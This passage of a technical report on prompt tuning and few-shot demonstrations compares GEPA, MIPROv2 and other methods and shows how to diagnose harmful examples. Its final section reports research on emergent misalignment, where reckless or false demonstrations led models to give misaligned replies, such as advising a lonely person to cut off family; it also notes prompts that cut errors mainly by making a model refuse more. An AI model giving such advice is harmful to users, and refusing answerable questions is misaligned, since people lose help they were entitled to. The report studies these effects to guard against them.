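| PaLM 2, MMLU | 65.8 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 72.3 |

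Searching for examples beat tuning the instruction in every row, by 3 to 10 points when the tuned instruction had no examples. Adding three random examples to the tuned instruction shrank the gap to between 0.4 and 3.1 points. These examples took no extra work to get, because they were validation problems that the model had already solved. So the table is strong evidence for including examples in these tasks, but weaker evidence for searching for them instead of tuning the instruction. Doing both worked best on BIG-Bench Hard, and it didn't have to take more evaluations. Using eight of the 32 evaluations on the instruction and 24 on the examples did nearly as well as using 32 on each.

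Some of the tuned instructions also contained examples. For a task about the order of adjectives, ProTeGi's best instruction included several validation questions with their answers, apparently copied from the criticism. The full instruction scored 84.5%. The copied questions alone scored 80.5%, and the instruction without them scored 71.0%.

A year later, Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA's instructions, with no demonstrations, beat MIPROv2's combination of the two. They gave both methods about the same number of runs and averaged the scores over six benchmarks:

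| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2, instructions only | not tested | 57.1 |
| MIPROv2, instructions and examples | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GEPA, instructions only | 54.9 | 65.2 |

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the change since 2024 mainly to newer models, which are better at following instructions and analysing their own mistakes. GEPA also had more information than MIPROv2, because it received written comments as well as scores. The comments can't be the whole explanation, because TextGrad, an older method that also revises instructions from written feedback, received the same ones and averaged 59.1 with GPT-4.1 mini.

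MIPROv2's average conceals large differences between tasks. Adding examples raised its score from 38.0 to 58.0 on HotpotQA's multi-document questions, but lowered it from 91.9 to 83.4 on a task about protecting private information. Scores fell by less on two other benchmarks and rose slightly on the two maths benchmarks.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Agrawal and colleagues did not compare GEPA's instructions alone with the same instructions plus examples found by search, the kind of combination that did best on BIG-Bench Hard. GEPA's instructions also contain a few examples. In one, a summary covers a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the next search should be "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". Developers can therefore usefully ask which mistakes a sentence of instruction can prevent and which need an example.

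### Comparisons from 2026

The closest recent test to the message task favours examples. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) compared ways of sorting users' queries with seven small models. A few-shot prompt was the best method for four of them:

| Model | GEPA | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 95.6 | 95.7 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 89.9 | 94.2 |
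| Mistral 7B | 82.9 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 48.9 | 67.8 |

With the smallest model, GEPA did worse than the standard prompt, which scored 60.4. With Qwen3.5 9B, all three prompts scored within about a point of one another, so the choice of prompt hardly matters for a model that already does the task well.

*PrefPO* (2026) found little difference between tuning methods on nine tasks. Its own method, which revises prompts after comparing pairs of outputs, scored highest on four tasks, MIPROv2 on three and GEPA on two. Its method averaged 0.875 and MIPROv2 averaged 0.873. GPT-4o averaged 0.713 with no examples and 0.829 with three ordinary worked examples, so most of the improvement required no tuning.

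GEPA has helped a reasoning model, but mainly by changing the form of its answers. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on held-out problems from MATH-500, a competition maths benchmark, from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt limited the response to the boxed answer and required exact values instead of decimals. Average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727. A hand-written prompt raised the score by two points, which could be chance. GEPA might have had little left to improve if a developer had first fixed the output format and the scoring script. In *p1* (2026), GEPA's scores stayed close to the untuned model's on several reasoning benchmarks.

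Results also vary between runs of the same method. *ClusterFewshot* (2026) ran MIPROv2 three times with Qwen2.5-7B on a small classification test and got scores of 68, 88 and 80. On GSM8K, three runs differed by only one point. A single run on a small test is therefore poor evidence that one tool is better than another.

It is unclear how well tuned prompts carry over to other models. Prompts that GEPA tuned on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself. But in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with prompts that GEPA had tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 than with hand-written ones, on both algebra and graduate-level science. The paper's percentages are consistent with tests of only 36 questions, so a gap of one or two questions means little. None of these comparisons includes GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

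### Call budgets and stopping rules

PromptWizard is cheap because it does little testing. Agarwal and colleagues count 69 model calls for a typical language task, costing five cents. That total includes only five calls to find five failure cases, which is enough only if the model gets every answer wrong. Microsoft Research's *PromptWizard* page lists 147 calls for GSM8K, compared with 915 for DSPy. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per benchmark with Qwen3 8B, mostly for validation. Its six GPT-4.1 mini experiments cost $86 in total.

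Validation helps most when there are several rewrites to choose from. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) tested this on a puzzle about who is telling the truth. Choosing the best of five rewrites by validation score clearly beat accepting a single rewrite untested. Testing a single rewrite and rejecting it if it did worse gave no significant improvement. At least on this task, the main benefit came from having more chances to find a good prompt.

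A revision loop also needs a limit on the number of rounds and the option to leave the prompt unchanged. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* stops after three rounds, and uses half of its examples to find failures and the other half to choose between rewrites. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) keeps the original prompt unless the tuned one beats it on the validation set.

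For the message task, with 200 messages in the candidate pool and 400 in the validation set, one round could go like this:

1. Run the current prompt on the pool and collect the failures (200 calls).
2. Have a strong model criticise the prompt and write five revised versions, some with a new sentence and some with a new example (about six calls).
3. Score all five on 100 validation messages and the best two on the other 300 (1,100 calls).
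4. Replace the current prompt only if the winner is clearly better. If the two prompts disagree on 40 of the 400 messages, the new one should get at least 27 of those right.

Three rounds take about 4,300 calls, including 400 to score the starting prompt. The company should never show the validation messages to the model that writes the criticism, because the revised prompt may otherwise include their answers. It should stop early if a round produces no clear winner, or if the remaining failures are messages that its staff label differently. It can then compare the finished prompt with the zero-shot prompt on the final test set.

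### Signs of overfitting

The clearest sign of overfitting is a gain that shrinks on new messages. Mitra and Mahmud compared 17 prompts that GPT-5 had revised with the originals. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation examples, which GPT-5 had also used as feedback, but by only 5.2 points on test examples. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, three did not improve on the test. A small training set makes overfitting worse. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% after tuning on 30 examples, while the untuned prompt scored 62.4%. The test had only 50 questions, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

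A prompt that keeps growing is another sign of overfitting. *TextReg* links overfitting to longer prompts and to narrow instructions that fit particular training examples. In *Beyond the Answer*, GEPA's final prompts were often about twice as long as its starting prompts. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, the last two revisions made the prompts longer and lowered the validation score, so GEPA returned an earlier, shorter version.

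For the message task, "Treat any sign of danger as urgent" should apply to next month's mail, while "Treat messages about chargers that smell of burning as urgent" is closer to a memorised answer. A colleague should delete instructions like the second and run the validation set again. A text search for phrases copied from the training messages will find the worst cases.

Sentences that look irrelevant can still make a prompt worse. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding it for prompts that didn't contradict the task but made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths. The prompt it found added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an instruction about the answer format. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10% because the model ended most replies with the words "final answer" instead of the number.

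## Finding out why examples make answers worse

When a demonstration set does worse than the zero-shot prompt, it is usually better to find the harmful demonstration and work out what the model learned from it than to delete the whole set, which would also remove whatever the good examples taught. The first thing to look for is a wrong label, but a correctly labeled demonstration can also lower accuracy.

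### Correct examples that lower accuracy

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (May 2026), Qiu, Peng and colleagues changed the inputs of demonstrations while keeping every answer correct. Their main test used 32 film-review sentences as demonstrations. One was "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled positive. The changed version had "can't" instead of "can" and the label negative. The test sentences stayed as they were. The table gives average accuracy over 100 random runs, in per cent, by the share of demonstrations changed:

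| Model | No demonstrations | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | All irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
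| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 96.5 | 96.9 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.1 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 100.0 |
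| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

With every demonstration changed, 12 of the 15 models scored below their zero-shot accuracy, seven of them by more than five points. With a quarter changed, no model lost more than 1.5 points. The test sentences were so easy that eight models got all of them right without demonstrations, which meant that demonstrations could lower those models' scores but not raise them.

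The last column is a control in which Qiu and colleagues replaced the inputs with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", still labelled positive or negative. Most models lost much less than they did with the changed reviews, so the harm came mainly from the content of those reviews rather than from having fewer ordinary ones. Llama 2 13B was an exception, and so was Qwen2.5 3B when only some of the inputs were replaced.

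Qiu and colleagues explain the loss as a shift in evidence. A model uses the whole set to infer what kind of input to expect and which words matter, as well as what the task is. If m is the weight that it gives to the changed demonstrations, then

evidence = (1 − m) × ordinary demonstrations + m × changed demonstrations

After many sentences in which praise follows "can't say", the model may treat praise itself as a sign of a negative review. The weight m can differ from the share of demonstrations changed, for example if the model relies more on demonstrations near the query. When 28 of the 32 demonstrations were changed, Llama 2 7B scored 72.9% with the changed ones in random positions and 58.1% with them at the end. Llama 3.1 8B did worst with them at the start. Since nobody measured m directly, the formula can fit almost any such result, and the researchers call it an abstraction. A simpler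 explanation is that a small model may overlook "can't", in which case the changed demonstrations look like ordinary reviews with reversed labels.

When Qiu and colleagues ran the same prompts on changed test sentences, ordinary demonstrations pushed 11 of the 15 models below their zero-shot scores. Qwen2.5 32B got 79.1% of these sentences right with no demonstrations, 37.3% with 32 ordinary ones and 99.2% with 32 changed ones. A mixture often worked well on both kinds of sentence. With a quarter of the demonstrations changed, Qwen2.5 72B scored 99.9% on ordinary sentences and 99.0% on changed ones. The two smallest models, Gemma 4 2B and Qwen3.5 2B, got worse on changed sentences as the prompt included more changed demonstrations, which neither explanation predicts.

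The logic test used eight demonstrations with worked reasoning. Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to the inputs and shuffled the order of the facts, but left the reasoning and answers unchanged. On easy puzzles, changing all eight demonstrations shifted each model's average by at most 1.3 points. On hard ones, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, just below its zero-shot score of 53.0%. Qwen2.5 14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, still well above its zero-shot score of 56.5%. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B scored slightly below zero-shot even with the original demonstrations.

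One maths experiment, which tested only Llama 2, added irrelevant numbers to 16 demonstrations, such as the weight of some marbles when the question was how many there were. On complex problems, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B models' accuracy did not fall. On simple problems, accuracy fell by 9.4 points for the 7B model and 6.4 points for the 70B model.

The effect shrinks in larger models, though not consistently. On film reviews, the largest model in each of the four newer families lost at most 0.6 points. But Llama 2 70B lost 12.4 points, far more than the 13B model, and Qwen3.5 9B lost as much as the 2B model. On hard logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 70B lost 5.3 points and Qwen2.5 72B lost 3.7, compared with 1.3 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.5 for Qwen3.5 27B. The leading models of late 2026 would probably lose little on edits this simple. That is less certain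 for a private rule, such as the company's definition of "urgent", because the model has to rely more on the demonstrations.

### Leaving out one example at a time

The utility of a demonstration is the change in error when it is removed:

utility = error without the example − error with it

A positive utility means that the example helps, and a negative one means that it does harm. To measure it, the company runs the full prompt on the validation set, then runs it again with each demonstration left out in turn. With four demonstrations and 400 messages, this takes 2,000 calls. Suppose the messages are a random sample of mail and the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

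| Demonstration left out | Its label | Errors in 400 | Error rate | Utility, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40 | 10.0% | |
| The card reader has died | urgent | 52 | 13.0% | +3.0 |
| Last month's invoice | not urgent | 46 | 11.5% | +1.5 |
| Love the new colours | not urgent | 42 | 10.5% | +0.5 |
| The charger smells of burning | urgent | 32 | 8.0% | −2.0 |

The charger message is correctly labeled but has negative utility. Before deleting it, the company should look at the messages whose answers changed. Suppose there are 20, and removing the charger message makes 14 answers right and six wrong. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in nine. The evidence is even weaker because the company tested four demonstrations and picked out the worst.

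The kind of error also matters. If the 14 errors that the charger message causes are all false alarms, and the six it prevents are all missed urgent messages, then counting each miss as ten false alarms, as before, it prevents the equivalent of 60 false alarms and causes 14. It is therefore well worth keeping, even though it increases the total number of errors. If the false alarms are mostly polite enquiries, the model has probably learned to treat politeness as a sign of urgency. A second demonstration, such as "No rush, but which charger fits the older model?" with the label "not urgent", could correct this.

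Leaving out a demonstration also changes the number of examples and the balance of classes, so replacing it with another message from the same class is a fairer check. If two demonstrations are nearly identical, each can have a utility of zero while the other remains, even if removing both would make the answers worse. Leaving one out is better for finding what is wrong with a particular prompt, while the influence estimates described earlier are better for choosing examples from a large pool because they average over many sets.

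### Symptoms, causes and repairs

Utility identifies the harmful example but not the reason. The pattern of errors often suggests one:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies reuse phrases, numbers or steps from a demonstration | The model treats a similar query as the same one | Search the replies for runs of five or more words from the prompt; swap in a demonstration on another subject | Change the names and numbers, or replace a long solution with a short principle |
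| In one class, most errors are on long messages, or most are on short ones | The demonstrations of one class are longer | Split the validation set into groups by length and compare accuracy for each class | Match the lengths across classes |
| One label is much more common than in real mail | Too many demonstrations have that label, or the labels form a pattern | Compare the share of each label with its real share; reorder the demonstrations | Balance and mix the classes, or adjust the cut-off |
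| Hard queries get the obvious answer | The demonstrations are all easy | Compare with the zero-shot prompt on hard queries only | Add a few hard examples from each class |
| Answers break a written rule | The demonstrations contradict the instruction | Have a colleague label the demonstrations using only the instruction | Correct whichever is out of date |
| Accuracy falls after a change of model | The set suited the old model | Run the zero-shot prompt and the old set on the new model | Keep the better prompt, then choose new examples if needed |
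| Tone or advice changes on unrelated requests | The model copies an attitude as well as a task | Ask unrelated questions with and without the demonstrations | Remove bad answers or mark them clearly as wrong |

If none of these fits and accuracy falls as the prompt grows, the cause may be over-prompting, and the company can try using fewer examples.

**Wording and length.** Copying is most likely when the demonstration closely resembles the query, as when the reasoning models tested by Wang and colleagues reused steps from a similar problem. The effect of length is harder to notice. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, Schoch and Ji (2025) took 16 demonstrations from two-class datasets, using the shortest inputs from one class and the longest from the other. They sorted the test items into six groups by length. The models, which had 2.7 to 8 billion weights, did worse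 on items whose length didn't match the demonstrations of their class. The bias generally appeared at about eight demonstrations and grew with more. In one dataset, an average difference of about three words between the classes was enough to cause it. In the message task, urgent messages may well be shorter, because people in a hurry write less. A set of demonstrations that exaggerates this difference could lead the model to miss a long report of a dangerous fault.

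**Labels.** Models can also continue a sequence of answers without doing the task. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes tests in which the demonstrations' answers were all the same or ran in order, such as 1, 2, 3. The right answer to the query broke the pattern, but OLMo3-7B tended to continue it. On letter counting with a repeated answer, its accuracy stayed near 0% throughout training. OLMo3-32B got the right answer more often, but its performance could collapse suddenly from one stage of training to the next. In the message prompt at the start of this report, the labels alternate between "urgent" and "not urgent", so the pattern alone gives the right answer to the query about the wedding parcel. Testing the same prompt on a message that isn't urgent would show whether the model relies on the alternation.

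**Difficulty.** Easy examples can make answers to harder queries worse, as in the film-review experiment, where ordinary demonstrations misled models about sentences with "can't". Demonstrations can also make answers to easy queries worse. *AdaptMI* (2025) sorts maths questions into five levels of difficulty for small models. Demonstrations matched to the skills in each question helped substantially on the three harder levels, but could do worse than a fixed set on the two easier ones. They made the answers longer, and the paper suggests that the models were overthinking simple questions. Chung and colleagues argue that a worked solution helps most when the model can follow its steps, so a more expert solution is not always a better demonstration. A company should therefore compare prompts on easy and hard queries separately, since a gain on one can hide a loss on the other.

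**Contradictions.** Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, gave models an instruction, such as to answer in a particular language, then showed them up to 50 earlier replies that broke it. They tested 13 models on 16 instructions, and the models' average rates of following the instructions ranged from 1% to 99%. Scores on standard capability benchmarks poorly predicted which models would keep following the instruction, so a stronger model won't necessarily ignore an outdated example.

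A single contradictory example can greatly reduce accuracy when the model has to learn the rule from the prompt. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, described earlier, tested small models that had to infer an arithmetic operation or the meanings of invented words. One contradictory example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points, and by up to 58. Accuracy fell even when the other seven examples were correct.

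To separate this fault from ordinary mistakes, the company can borrow a measure from *When Context Misleads* (2026), which tests whether models apply a rule from their demonstrations where it doesn't belong:

share following the right rule = right answers / (right answers + answers that fit the demonstrations' rule)

Suppose an old demonstration contradicts the refund rule by ignoring discounts. Of 100 replies, 60 give the right refund, 20 give the full price, and 20 are wrong in other ways. Among the 80 replies that give either the right refund or the full price, 60 / 80 = 75% are right. If correcting the demonstration raises this share, the contradiction was part of the problem. The other 20 errors need a different fix.

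**Example sets from an older model.** A prompt that suited an older model may still be the best one available for its replacement. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved tuned prompts between models in 49 combinations. Average accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. A prompt tuned on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku worked about as well on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite as versions adapted by hand or by software. Some of the software-adapted versions led to fewer errors mainly because the model refused to answer more often, which would not show up if accuracy were measured only on answered questions.

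*Prompt Migration* (2025) recommends running a set of test tasks on the new model, revising the prompts that fail, and repeating until every test passes. A separate set of regression tests then checks the rest of the workload, which guards against overfitting to the first set. The software company Tursio reports that this cut migration time from a couple of months to a couple of weeks.

### Misbehaviour outside the task

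Bad answers in a prompt can affect replies on other subjects. When a narrow set of harmful examples leads to harmful behaviour more generally, researchers call it emergent misalignment. They first saw it in fine-tuned models, and Afonin and colleagues later found it with examples in the prompt.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave models eight demonstrations of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, then asked 64 broader questions. Another model judged whether each reply was coherent and misaligned. Averaged over ten different sets of eight, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned replies 30.6% of the time after the financial advice and 32.3% after the sports advice. On the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, health and crime, the rates were still 28.6% and 31.4%. For example, one reply to a question about loneliness after moving abroad recommended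 cutting off all contact with friends and family at home.

They also tried demonstrations that gave false answers to factual questions, which are closer to the mistakes a company might leave in a prompt. The rates of misaligned replies were:

| Model | After reckless financial advice | After false factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6% | 6.2% |
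| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0% |

Each zero comes from only 32 replies, so the true rate could be a few per cent. Still, the difference between models is large. The subject of the advice also matters, since on Gemini bad medical advice had less effect (4.7%) than bad financial advice.

How the prompt presented the bad answers mattered even more. In a test with one set of financial advice, 37.5% of Gemini's replies were misaligned when the advice appeared as ordinary demonstrations. When the prompt labeled the same questions and answers as negative examples, none of 128 replies were misaligned. This is a stronger reason to mark wrong answers than any of the accuracy results in the earlier section on incorrect demonstrations. It shows that the model didn't imitate the marked answers, but not that it learned anything useful from them.

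Liu and colleagues did not test mislabelled customer messages, and a model cannot give reckless advice when the prompt's schema allows only "urgent" and "not urgent". The risk is greater when the model drafts replies. Suppose the company uses old support replies as demonstrations, and a few of them mislead customers about their right to a refund. The model might learn to mislead customers about deliveries and repairs too, which tests on refund questions alone would miss.

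An employee should therefore read every reply before it goes into the prompt. The company can then ask the model about 60 questions on other subjects, with and without the demonstrations, and have someone compare the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. If none of the 60 replies is bad, the true rate of bad replies could still be as high as about 5%, so the company should also keep reading a sample of the replies it sends to customers.
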